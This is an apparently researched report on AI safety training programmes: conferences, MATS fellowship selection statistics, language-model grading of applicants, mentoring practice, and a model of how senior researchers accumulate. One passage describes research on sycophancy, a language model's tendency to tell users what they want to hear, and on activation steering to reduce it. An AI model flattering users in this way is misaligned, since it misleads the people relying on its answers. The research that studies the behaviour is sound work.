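A mathematics professor can find out whether alignment is interesting without doing five weeks of programming exercises. A few days with good problems and people who understand them may be enough, and organisers have begun to hold larger meetings for such researchers.

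ILIAD is a conference on the mathematical side of alignment, first held in 2024. Iliad invited 150 to 200 people to Berkeley for five days in August 2026 (*Announcing*). Participants propose and lead the sessions, on subjects that include agent foundations and scalable oversight. Tickets are free, and those who need it can get help with travel and accommodation.

For people who wanted to continue, Iliad scheduled a three-week introductory course on alignment immediately after the 2026 conference, and a three-month fellowship from September. In its *Announcement* of an earlier round, Iliad said it would choose people for their excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, and that doing well in the course could lead to a fellowship. Iliad (2026) later added three more groups of fellows before the end of the year, because it expects powerful AI soon and was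 pleased with the number and quality of its applicants. The courses and fellowships are open to younger people as well as established academics.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, looks more directly for researchers who would never apply to a bootcamp. It has run a series of Alignment Workshops since 2023, several of them alongside large machine learning conferences. One took place in New Orleans in December 2023, just before NeurIPS, and another in Vienna in July 2024, just before ICML. These researchers already travel to the conferences, so a workshop adds only a day or two to their trip.

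Levine tries to reach mathematicians through a survey article rather than a meeting. He organises it by branch of mathematics so that readers can turn straight to their own, and ends each section with an open problem for someone who knows nothing about AI safety. One problem is to find how long a proof two FairBots would need before they could cooperate, which picks up a question from MIRI's 2013 workshop where the original theorem left off.

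The results of such efforts are harder to measure than the number of people who graduate from a bootcamp. Professors who become interested in alignment mostly stay in the same job, so they won't appear in a list of people hired, but they may start giving alignment problems to their doctoral students.

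## How programmes choose among applicants

Unlike an introductory course, a fellowship can take only as many people as its mentors will supervise, so it rejects nearly all applicants. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, although Żurek had not yet published the data behind this figure. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, typically accepts about 3% and says similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. The ARENA bootcamp's acceptance rate was 4.7% in May 2026.

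MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a commenter who spoke for the programme in an online discussion, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Among applicants who completed every stage, the 2025 rate was about 7%.

Acceptance rates make the field look a little more closed than it is, because people apply to several programmes at once. If the decisions were independent, someone with a 3% chance at each of five programmes would have a 14% chance of at least one offer. Żurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, presumably because they would rather leave a place empty than give it to someone they have doubts about.

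### Applying to MATS

MATS selects applicants in three stages for the programme that starts in January 2027. Applicants first choose one or more of seven broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or biosecurity. They describe their background, write two answers of 200 to 600 words, name two referees and take a 20-minute reasoning test with numerical, probability and spatial problems.

The second stage depends on the track. Empirical applicants take one or two tests of research taste and programming, and the programming test lasts three to five hours. Those who do well enough choose streams and answer each stream's questions. Applicants in the other tracks go straight to choosing streams. At this point, MATS sends the referees of selected candidates a form, so the referees don't have to write a letter.

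In the third stage, mentors read the applications to their streams, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they would like to work with. Applicants also rank the streams, and a matching procedure combines both sets of rankings. MATS then sends each successful applicant a single offer, so nobody can hold several offers while other people wait.

MATS describes its ideal applicant as someone who knows about as much as a graduate of BlueDot's technical course and has done technical research, generally at postgraduate level. It encourages people who fall short to apply anyway. One such applicant explains in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) how they got into the autumn 2026 round with three research papers but no machine learning on their CV. They wrote about 4,500 words for nine streams, and eight rejected them. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, interviewed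 them for 25 minutes, including a presentation on a paper they had received the day before. The application took 35 to 40 hours, though they think 24 would have been enough.

OpenAI's own safety fellowship had already turned this person down, and so had Astra, a fellowship run by the research centre Constellation. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, another applicant, yeedrag (2025), reports getting an offer from Astra but not from MARS, an unpaid and mostly online programme. Programmes clearly disagree about the same people, though the MARS rejection may be weak evidence of this, since none of the MARS projects interested yeedrag.

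### An unsigned analysis

The most detailed evidence on how well MATS chooses is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a collection of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It is anonymous, and MATS doesn't appear to have published or acknowledged it. It is probably genuine, because it uses applications and mentors' evaluations that only MATS would normally have, and its totals fit the 120 fellows and 100 mentors that MATS announced for summer 2026. But it contains errors, such as describing the summer programme as having just started when MATS had scheduled it for June. A language model probably did part of the work, because the collection's notes mention an instruction file for Anthropic's coding assistant. The results are provisional until MATS confirms them.

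The table follows the summer 2026 applicants, using the counts in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a closer look from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

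The collection's summary gives rounder numbers, with about 600 people in the last stage and 120 offers. MATS let in some people whose scores were too low through side routes, which may explain part of the gap between 600 and 804.

The analysis found that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who could name a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of other applicants. These referees may know what mentors want to hear, or the applicants who name them may have more relevant experience. Either way, newcomers from other fields are at a disadvantage, and they will face the same disadvantage with employers, who also rely on references.

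### The programming test

In three earlier rounds, MATS gave applicants a commercial programming test called CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with who got in and with how mentors rated the fellows during the programme.

The first comparison uses AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who got in had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who didn't. A test no better than a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1. The second comparison uses a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the fellows' order by test score exactly matches their order by rating, and 0 means that the two orders have no tendency to agree.

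| MATS round | AUC for getting in | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

Applicants who did well on MATS's programming test were more likely to get in, but their mentors later rated them no higher than other fellows. An analysis of these results recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. MATS still tests programming, but applicants for autumn 2026 had to write evaluations of a language model's output instead of solving standard coding puzzles.

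Programming may still matter. Mentors rate only the applicants who got in, whose scores vary much less than those of all applicants. Scores that vary little can't explain much of the variation in ratings, so the correlation shrinks, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

A second effect can push the correlation below zero. Fellows who got in despite a poor programming score probably had some other strength, such as a good knowledge of AI safety, so the weaker programmers among the fellows will tend to be better at other things. Round 8 fits this explanation. Programming scores had a correlation of −0.33 with mentors' ratings of fellows' knowledge of AI safety, but only −0.08 with ratings of how well they carried out research. Round 9 doesn't show the same pattern.

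The other information in an application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the programming score with education and, for rounds 8 and 9, with reviewers' scores for things like publications and independence in research. These features explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings from one fellow to another in round 7, 34% in round 8 and 26% in round 9. The analysis gives the overall figure as at most about a quarter, although two of the three figures are higher. With only 55 to 67 fellows a round and at least seven features in the later rounds, chance alone would account for more than a tenth of the variation, so even a quarter may be too high.

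Part of the problem is that mentors' ratings are hard to predict from any application form. Mentors score fellows on four qualities, but the four scores mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors form one overall impression and base every score on it. Different mentors may also have different standards.

### How much a good score can do

Suppose a programme scores 2,200 applicants and admits the top 5.4%, or about 120 people. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true ability, they explain a quarter of the variance in ability, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation.

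Both score and ability follow a bell curve, and the example gives them in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. About two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about one in 44 is more than two standard deviations above it.

To get in, an applicant needs a score at least 1.61 standard deviations above average. The people who get in have an average score of 2.03. Their average ability is lower, because some of them had high scores through luck:

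average ability = 0.5 × 2.03 ≈ 1.0

So the fellows are about one standard deviation better than the average applicant, not two.

An applicant whose true ability is two standard deviations above average has an expected score of 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, which is 0.61 below the cutoff. Luck and other factors unrelated to ability spread the actual score around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87. This applicant therefore has about a 24% chance of passing the cutoff, compared with about 3% for an average applicant.

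About 50 of the 2,200 applicants would be at least this able. The programme would admit about 16 of them and reject 34. About one in eight fellows would be less able than the average applicant. Even with a better score, one that had a correlation of 0.7 with ability, the applicant's chance of admission would be only 39%.

The example also shows how range restriction weakens a correlation. The fellows' scores have a standard deviation of only 0.37, compared with 1 for all applicants, which lowers the correlation between score and ability from 0.5 to 0.21. In a group of 70 fellows, a correlation that small could easily look like zero. Nobody knows the true correlation at MATS, but a test that was quite useful for choosing fellows could still show a near-zero correlation among them.

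### Doctors and medical researchers

Medical schools and hospitals have chosen trainees for much longer, and their results look similar. *A Critical Disconnect* (Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, 2020) studied new doctors in five American emergency medicine programmes. It tested whether exam results, medical school grades, a standard letter of evaluation and each doctor's place on the programme's own ranking predicted supervisors' ratings of 23 skills after the first year. Only 213 doctors had complete records, and almost none of the measures predicted any of the ratings. The strongest link that held up was between a licensing exam and medical knowledge. Doctors who scored one standard deviation higher on the exam were rated 0.08 points higher, on a scale that supervisors mark in half-points.

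A closer comparison is the MD-PhD, a combined degree for doctors who plan to do research. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues analysed data on 4,659 alumni from across the United States and 593 graduates of two medical schools. College grades, admission test scores and the other applicant metrics did not predict how well people did on the programme, how much research they did later or where they worked. The result was the same when they compared only the top and bottom fifths.

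These samples are much larger than MATS's, which makes the MATS result less likely to be a fluke. But the medical studies have the same weakness, because they include only people who were admitted. Students with poor grades mostly never became trainee doctors, so nobody knows how they would have done.

Following up rejected applicants, as Thomas-Walters recommends, would help here too. A programme could also choose by lottery among applicants near the cut-off, then compare those admitted with those rejected a few years later. This would barely lower the quality of the intake if the ranking at that point is as uncertain as it seems. More modestly, the MATS analysis suggests using scores to remove the weakest candidates but not relying on small differences in score among the best.

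It isn't clear that MATS has become better at choosing. In the analysis, mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, though the MATS commenter in the 2025 discussion thought they had consistently risen. A critic there thought the typical fellow had got worse, and said half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The MATS commenter denied this but agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could carry out experiments well. The flat ratings don't settle the disagreement, because mentors may expect more than they used to and may not be rating what the critic cares about.

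### Grading by language models

Before summer 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants, with some central review in the round just before. According to the analysis, MATS then centralised the process and gave language models much of the early work. A model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Models then graded the rest against written criteria, and for empirical applicants they combined the grades into one score:

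score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The research grade counted in full if the applicant's experience matched the streams' work, but lost 15% if the experience was in a neighbouring area and 40% if it was in a distant one.

This score predicted fairly well which applicants the mentors would choose, with an AUC of 0.82 for all empirical applicants and 0.68 for those in the last stage. The first figure overstates the score's accuracy, because applicants with low scores mostly never reached a mentor. The second is just below 0.70, which Brass and colleagues cite as the usual minimum for an acceptable predictor, but range restriction lowers it, so the score's real predictive value probably lies between the two. Interpretability mentors gave more weight to mathematics, and control mentors gave more to software engineering, so no single score could suit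 all mentors.

The model's score can agree with mentors' judgements without identifying good researchers. One stream, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, set a five-hour engineering test that MATS had no part in designing. Among the 87 people who took it, test results barely correlated with the model's score (about 0.05). They had already passed several rounds of selection, so this is weak evidence against the score, but there is no good evidence for it either. Mentors had not yet rated the summer fellows when the analysis appeared.

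The models also recommended applicants to each stream. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* emphasises that they had recommended 97.7% of the applicants whom streams eventually ranked, but they recommended 91% of all applications, so picking the same number at random would have done nearly as well. Their strong recommendations were more useful. Streams ranked 5.9% of strongly recommended applicants, 2.1% of those with a weak recommendation and under 1% of those whom the models advised rejecting. Mentors had seen the recommendations, though, and may sometimes have followed them.

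The main argument for using models is the amount of reading. One person spending 15 minutes on each of 2,200 applications would need about 14 weeks. Żurek points out that human reviewers at the big fellowships have very little time for each application, so the realistic alternative to a model that reads every application in full is a rushed human reviewer.

A model's mistakes are more uniform, however. When programmes judge applicants differently, a good candidate whom one underrates has another chance elsewhere, as the autumn 2026 applicant did. If they all used similar models and criteria, someone with an unusual background might be rejected everywhere for the same reason.

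MATS forbids applicants to write any part of an application with a language model unless a particular test permits it, and it may disqualify those who do. In summer 2026, detection software flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it checked. On one widely answered question, streams ranked 5.1% of the people whose answer was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose answer looked human. The flagged answers may have been worse, or reviewers may have marked them down. Some flags will also have been wrong, and people who used a model only to correct their English are especially at risk of being wrongly flagged.

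### Passing on rejected candidates

If selection is this uncertain, many rejected applicants are nearly as good as those admitted. In the worked example, the 120 applicants just below the cut-off would average 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in ability, compared with 1.0 for the fellows. Another programme would do far better to start its search with them than with people who haven't been screened.

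Most applicants currently receive a polite rejection letter. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares these letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all of them suggest applying again, and nearly half recommend BlueDot, which is little use to someone who has already taken its courses. ML4Good, which runs introductory programmes, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant, and invites overqualified applicants to teach. Applying again is reasonable advice for people who came close. About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and they did better than first-time applicants, mostly at the early stages.

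Field-builders have proposed several ways to do more:

- A programme could tell strong candidates that they only just missed, and list similar programmes with open applications. This costs almost nothing.
- *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* suggests that programmes write recommendation letters for strong candidates they reject, so that the next programme has less to check. A letter takes longer to write than a rejection.
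- Żurek suggests letting such candidates go straight to another programme's second round.
- Programmes could share a database of promising applicants. Someone is already building one, but it is not yet public.

A second-round invitation would save applicants a few hours, but most of the work comes later. In summer 2026, 678 people reached MATS's last stage without getting an offer. If each spent 18 hours, the amount the autumn applicant thinks reasonable before any interview, together they spent about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work. Applicants would save much of that time only if programmes accepted one another's tests and essays.

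One writer on rejection letters doubts that programmes trust each other enough to redirect applicants, or that their staff have time to do so. Applicants also tailor their applications to each fellowship, which makes it hard to tell where else they might fit. Data protection law may be another obstacle, although Żurek notes that many application forms already ask for permission to share details with other employers.

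Sharing information about applicants could also spread mistakes, though this danger is less obvious. If programmes shared everyone's scores, one unusually poor result on a programming test could hurt a person's chances across the field. Programmes can mostly avoid this by sharing only the names of people they would have liked to take.

MATS could try it on a small scale. In summer 2026, it put 63 people on its waiting list, and at least one stream had ranked each of them. With the candidates' permission, MATS could pass that list to the fellowships that still had empty places. The list is short enough for their staff to read.

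## How a mentored research fellowship works

Selected applicants spend ten to twelve weeks doing research under a mentor. MATS has changed the details many times since it began as a small trial, but fellows still work on problems close to their mentor's research and discuss their progress every week.

### From one mentor to a hundred

The trial took place in late 2021. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative asked the people teaching the AGI Safety Fundamentals course to recommend promising participants. It interviewed them and paid those it chose to work 10 hours a week for six weeks. They went through a reading list from the only mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, and each wrote a post explaining and extending an existing piece of research. Hubinger used the posts to decide who could go on to spend two months on a problem from his own list of problems.

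MATS originally stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", and its organisers wanted people who would reason about alignment from first principles rather than run experiments. The name now stands for "Machine Alignment Transparency and Security", and many of its fellows run experiments on language models.

MATS's *Summer 2022* describes the first full-scale round, which had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* lists 17 mentors for the next round. MATS's *Summer 2023* reports 60 fellows and 15 mentors for that summer's round. The summer 2026 round had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS then added its first autumn round, bringing the total to three rounds a year.

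By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni, about as many people as McAleese counted in all of technical AI safety in 2025. Some of those alumni work on policy, though, and others have left the field.

### Pay, housing and computing

The MATS Winter 2027 programme runs for 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April, in Berkeley and London. Fellows work 40 hours a week and receive $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in total, up from $15,000 for the 12-week summer 2026 programme. MATS also pays for travel, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners. It can arrange a visa for the United States but not for Britain.

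MATS fellows on technical tracks can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, and fellows on other tracks can spend up to $8,000. The MATS home page lists a single computing budget of $24,000, which equals three months at the lower rate. At the higher rate, a fellow's experiments could cost more than twice as much as their stipend.

A participant in the January to March 2026 round writes in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* that they had assumed they could pay for their own experiments out of a salary if MATS rejected them, but no longer think so. The allowance was then $1,000 a week, and the participant and a teammate asked for another $3,000. A few fellows who used reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months.

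Money also speeds up research. This participant at first left experiments running overnight, then realised that 32 graphics processors could do in half an hour what two did in eight hours, at about the same price. They could then see a result, change the experiment and run it again before lunch.

### Settling on a project

Fellows are usually matched to a stream before they are assigned a project. Anthropic's mentors begin their stream with a pitch session. In summer 2026, MATS expected dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations to present projects they wanted to supervise. Fellows may also pitch ideas. They have about a week to try out the projects they like before submitting their preferences, and they start on an assigned project in the second week. The person who pitched it becomes the primary mentor and makes the main decisions at each milestone.

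Mentors differ in how much choice they give fellows over their projects, according to the stream descriptions in MATS's *Autumn 2026*. In one cybersecurity stream, the mentors set the direction and fellows decide how to pursue it. One biosecurity mentor will consider almost any idea in the area that seems useful and feasible. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory nonprofit in Berkeley, a fellow and mentor agree on a project that suits ARC's goals, and most fellows work on several projects during their stay.

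*MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* describes one fellow's time in Team Shard, a stream led by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. The team spent about five of its twelve weeks running small experiments to find a project worth doing. Most other teams, as far as the fellow could tell, took two weeks at most. The longer search gives fellows practice at judging which projects are worth doing, the skill they most lack, but leaves only seven weeks to carry out the project.

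About halfway through, fellows submit a research plan. MATS asks them to describe how AI might cause the harm their project addresses, how the results would help prevent it, and what they will produce. Writing the plan makes fellows who have been absorbed in code explain why their experiments matter, though it comes too late to serve as much of a proposal. MATS has also used the plans to decide who gets an extension.

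### The working week

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, which adds up to 12 of the 480 hours they work over twelve weeks. Fellows in the winter of 2023–24 reported a median of two hours a week of communication with their mentor. At ARC, two or three hours of meetings a week are not unusual. In an agent foundations stream, each fellow has an hour alone with the mentor and a two-hour group meeting every week. The biosecurity mentor who lets fellows choose almost any topic meets them for half an hour on Mondays and Thursdays, and warns them not to expect help with debugging code.

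Between meetings, mentors and fellows communicate mostly by text message. Mentors have full-time jobs and answer when they are free, so the Team Shard fellow advises replying to them immediately, while they are still available.

Team Shard met on Thursdays. Fellows had just under an hour to present the week's experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week. One fellow calls Thursday the day "where experiments went to die", and sometimes found out that a full day's work could never have succeeded. The fellow also learned that they could work much faster and try more ambitious things than they had thought.

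Research managers handle much of what would otherwise take up the mentor's hour with a fellow. MATS developed the role in autumn 2023, in a trial with fellows mentored by Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. Each week a staff member asked every fellow about their progress, obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. He said the summaries gave him almost all the value of his individual check-ins.

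Managers now meet most fellows and mentors weekly. They help with research plans, conference submissions and job applications, and MATS lists productivity coaching among their services. The Team Shard fellow thought of them as life coaches who specialise in research. A manager can save the mentor some time by noticing that a fellow has been stuck for a week or has misunderstood what the mentor wants, but usually can't judge whether an experiment is worth running.

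Fellows can also attend two or three seminars or workshops a week and give short talks about their own work. The Team Shard fellow found conversations at dinner more useful. Twice, the fellow learned from a casual conversation that other people were already pursuing an idea the fellow had meant to work on. Someone working alone in a country with few alignment researchers would probably have found out only when the other group published.

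Many people treat the official 40 hours a week as a minimum. This fellow thought most of the others worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and part of the weekend, and found that surprisingly sustainable because MATS took care of meals, housing and errands. People with children or other commitments can't easily work such hours. MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates attend for 20 hours a week, but not if they need a US visa through MATS.

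The programme ends with a symposium, where fellows present posters to one another and to people who work in AI safety.

### How research taste is taught

A course can teach someone to build a transformer because the teacher knows what a working one looks like. But research taste concerns decisions that nobody can check yet, such as which problem to choose, which odd result deserves another day of work, and whether an experiment will settle the question.

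People improve at such decisions by making them and finding out whether they were right, which can take a long time. A programming mistake often shows up within minutes, but a badly chosen project may look fine for six months. *A model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with successful researchers, suggests that research is harder to learn than programming because the feedback is worse. Someone who picks two projects a year on their own gets only ten chances in five years to learn how to pick one.

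A mentor can shorten the wait for feedback. For example, a mentor might explain within minutes why a fellow's proposed experiment won't distinguish between the two explanations the fellow has in mind. The fellow can learn more from the meeting by guessing the mentor's answer beforehand and asking about any difference. This works because a mentor has seen many projects fail and can recognise the signs, even without ever having written them down.

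In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, suggests exercises for developing research taste deliberately. In one, people list their research ideas and ask a mentor they respect to rate each one. Olah admits that a rating is usually worse feedback than carrying out the idea, but people can get vastly more ratings. A course could set this exercise too, but it would need someone with good taste to rate the ideas, and courses don't hire ordinary discussion facilitators for that.

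One problem with this way of teaching is that fellows learn what their mentor would say, which may not be right. Experts in alignment disagree so much that a fellow can become very good at predicting one mentor's opinions and still have poor judgement. Talking with other mentors and fellows helps, which is a good reason to put different streams in the same building.

A mentor can make the important decisions without teaching the fellow to make them. Arthur Conmy, who runs an interpretability stream, tells applicants that he finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone to carry out research quickly from scratch. Steering the project is a sensible way to get good research done in three months, but a fellow who executes someone else's plan well may finish with a strong paper and little practice at choosing a problem.

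There is little evidence on how much research taste improves. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows to rate their own progress on ten-point scales. On average, they reported an improvement of 1.35 points in research taste, compared with 1.53 in technical depth and 1.93 in breadth of knowledge. This is consistent with taste developing slowly, though people with little taste can't easily judge how much they have gained.

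Neel Nanda, who has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, gives applicants some research practice before the main programme. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) planned a five-week online programme for about 32 of his applicants, with about eight continuing to the full twelve weeks. In an earlier version, participants watched Nanda do research live, then spent two weeks on a project in pairs. He used the projects to decide whom to keep. Even those who don't continue have seen an experienced researcher make decisions and have made some of their own.

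### From a first result to a published paper

Nina Panickssery was a fellow under Hubinger in summer 2023. Her project was on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and a technique called activation steering.

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researcher runs the model on pairs of answers, one sycophantic and one not, and compares the numbers:

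steering vector = average activations for sycophantic answers − average activations for the other answers

While the model is writing, the researcher then changes its activations:

new activations = normal activations + strength × steering vector

A positive strength should make the model more sycophantic, and a negative one less.

In *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (2023), Panickssery made a steering vector from questions about opinions and tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The vector could raise or lower the model's score, even though TruthfulQA's questions had nothing to do with the user's opinions. This suggested that agreeing with a user and repeating a popular mistake have something in common inside the model.

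Her follow-up, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, tested the method on a Llama 2 chat model, which had been trained on human feedback. The method worked there too, and adding the vector made the model more sycophantic and less accurate. This was a more useful test because people mostly use models that have had such training.

Alex Turner gave feedback and ideas for the follow-up. His group had already steered an older model in a similar way, so he knew the technique well. The paper *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which has six authors including Turner and Hubinger, extended the method to other behaviours. It came out in December 2023, several months after the twelve-week programme finished, and won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a major conference on language processing. According to MATS's short profile *Nina Panickssery*, she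 went on to work at Anthropic and to mentor fellows herself.

Three other fellows described how advice changed their project in *How (not) to choose a research project*. They were working under John Wentworth, a theorist, and spent their first week choosing a topic. They decided to look for a general method of turning intuitive concepts, such as roundness, into exact mathematical definitions, hoping it would then work for concepts that matter in alignment, such as agency. After some reading and a conversation with Turner, who wasn't their mentor, they concluded that the project "sucked" and started again.

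All this happened within their first three weeks. Alone, they might have spent months on the project before giving it up. If the conversation had come in week nine, they would have had almost nothing to show for the programme.

### What twelve weeks leave out

In a twelve-week programme, a fellow who spends two weeks choosing a project and one preparing the final presentation has nine weeks for research. The autumn 2026 programme lasted only ten weeks, which leaves seven. That is long enough to test an idea, but often too short to repeat the experiments, rule out other explanations and write a paper. Some fellows don't get that far. A former software engineer who worked under Owain Evans writes in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* that they got little done at MATS, partly through their own fault, but later found work in the field that suited them.

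Most fellows therefore continue into the extension, as 75 of 98 did after one round. It lasts six months, and fellows can apply for another six. A fellow needs a strong project and the mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess the work without knowing whose it is. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend with it. This is plausible, because if three quarters of fellows stay for 26 weeks, the extension adds an average of 19.5 weeks per fellow to the first twelve, or 62% of the total.

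The extension used to be shorter and harder to get. In 2024 it lasted four months, and fellows generally had to find their own grants, so they wrote applications while trying to finish their research. MATS now arranges the funding, which is a stipend of $7,680 a month plus a computing budget. For autumn 2026 fellows, the stipend also has to cover housing, so someone renting in Berkeley may have less to live on than during the main programme.

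MATS reviewed the 2024 extension, which had 36 fellows. Almost all stayed because they felt that ten weeks had only been enough to get their research started and that they were far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could assess. Fellows had fewer events to attend and more freedom to work with people from other streams.

The fellows also saw less of their mentors, which made research managers more useful. Some junior fellows had little experience working with a manager and weren't sure how to make use of one, and MATS concluded that its managers should sometimes give more direction.

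About three quarters of the fellows in the review had published something, counting blog posts and code. The peer-reviewed share is unclear because MATS gives 57% both as a share of everyone and as a share of those who published. If the second is right, the share of everyone is 43%. The surveys had only 16 and 18 respondents, and mentors had already picked out the more promising projects, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much the extra months contributed. A third of fellows said they had done less than they hoped, a third about as much, and a third more.

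The extension also gives people time to look for a job. The Team Shard fellow recommends waiting until then to start looking, because interviews take time away from the project and a good reference from the mentor is a newcomer's best asset.

### Other fellowships

MATS acts like a broker between fellows and mentors, whom it doesn't employ. It attracts good mentors with the promise of good fellows, and vice versa. Other programmes arrange this differently and vary in how much of a fellow's time they take.

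| Programme | Who employs the mentors | Fellow's time |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Many companies, nonprofits and universities | Full time, 10 to 12 weeks |
| SPAR | Many organisations and universities | 5 to 20 hours a week |
| Astra | Many organisations | Full time |
| Pivotal | Many organisations | Full time, nine weeks |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Mainly Anthropic | Full time |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | Nearly five months |
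| GovAI | GovAI and outside organisations | Full time, three months |

SPAR's participants can find out whether they like research without moving or leaving a job or university. But they get less done between meetings with their mentor. Someone who works 10 hours a week needs a month to do what a MATS fellow does in a week, so a mentor who meets weekly with each of them spends four times as much time per hour of the SPAR participant's work as per hour of the fellow's.

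Astra is the most similar to MATS, with mentors from various organisations, and is based at Constellation's offices in Berkeley. Pivotal's programme is shorter, so its fellows have even less time to finish a paper. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) trains people to study policy. Its fellows need little computing power, and their work often ends in a report for officials rather than a conference paper.

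AI companies have started their own fellowships. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, either remotely or at Constellation, and have to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. OpenAI gives them a stipend, computing support and credits for using its models, but no access to its internal systems.

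A company that employs a fellowship's mentors can make supervision part of their jobs and later hire fellows whose work it already knows. It can also choose which subjects fellows work on, so someone who wants to study agent foundations or criticise a company's safety plans may be better off with an outside mentor.

The programmes overlap. Anthropic's researchers mentor at MATS as well as in their own company's programme. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) had two Anthropic fellows as its first authors, but only one of its six other authors worked at Anthropic. The other five came from nonprofits and universities. One of the fellows, Alex Cloud, was working at Anthropic and helping to lead Team Shard by January 2026.

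## The shortage of senior mentors

Fellowships need experienced people to supervise research, and so do the organisations fellows hope to join. For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 about the staff AI safety organisations need. He found that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise juniors. Even an organisation with money to hire may have to hold back, because each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality falls.

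Teichman doesn't say what that number is or how many interviewees raised the problem, and he describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative analysis. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. They included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Interviewees were typically founders, hiring managers, or team or programme leaders. Few of the interviews were about governance, so the finding applies mainly to technical research.

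MATS has an interest in the subject because it raises money by arguing that AI safety lacks good researchers. Ryan Kidd, one of its two executive directors, helped edit the study, and the published version ends by inviting donations. But a shortage of supervisors is an awkward finding for an organisation that trains juniors, which makes it a little more believable. A funder could reasonably ask why MATS should train more people than anyone has time to supervise. The finding doesn't hold everywhere, though, because some larger organisations clearly had room to grow and couldn't get approval to hire.

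### How fast the field can train its own seniors

A simple model shows why the shortage is slow to fix. Let S(t) be the number of senior researchers at the start of year t, meaning people who are able to supervise someone else's research. Then

S(t+1) = (1 − a) × S(t) + m × k × p × q × S(t − d)

The first term is the seniors who remain from the year before. The second is former fellows who have now become senior themselves.

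| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Share of seniors who leave each year | 0.05 |
| m | Share of seniors who mentor | 0.3 |
| k | Fellows per mentor each year | 2 |
| p | Share of fellows who stay in the field | 0.75 |
| q | Share of those who later become able to mentor | 0.3 |
| d | Years from the end of the fellowship until then | 4 |

The value of p is based on MATS's report that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The other values are guesses, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

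With 100 seniors, 30 would mentor 60 fellows a year. Of those fellows, 45 would stay in the field and 13 or 14 would become senior four years later. Meanwhile, five of the 100 seniors would leave each year. That suggests growth of about 8.5%, but the true rate is lower, because the people becoming senior this year trained when there were fewer mentors. If S multiplies by the same factor g every year, the formula becomes

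g = 0.95 + 0.135 / g⁴

and the solution is g ≈ 1.058, or growth of about 6% a year. At that rate the number of seniors takes about 12 years to double.

If each mentor took four fellows a year instead of two, growth would rise to about 12%, and the number of seniors would double in about six years. Doubling the share of seniors who mentor, or the share of fellows who become able to mentor, would have the same effect. Halving the delay to two years would raise growth only to about 7%.

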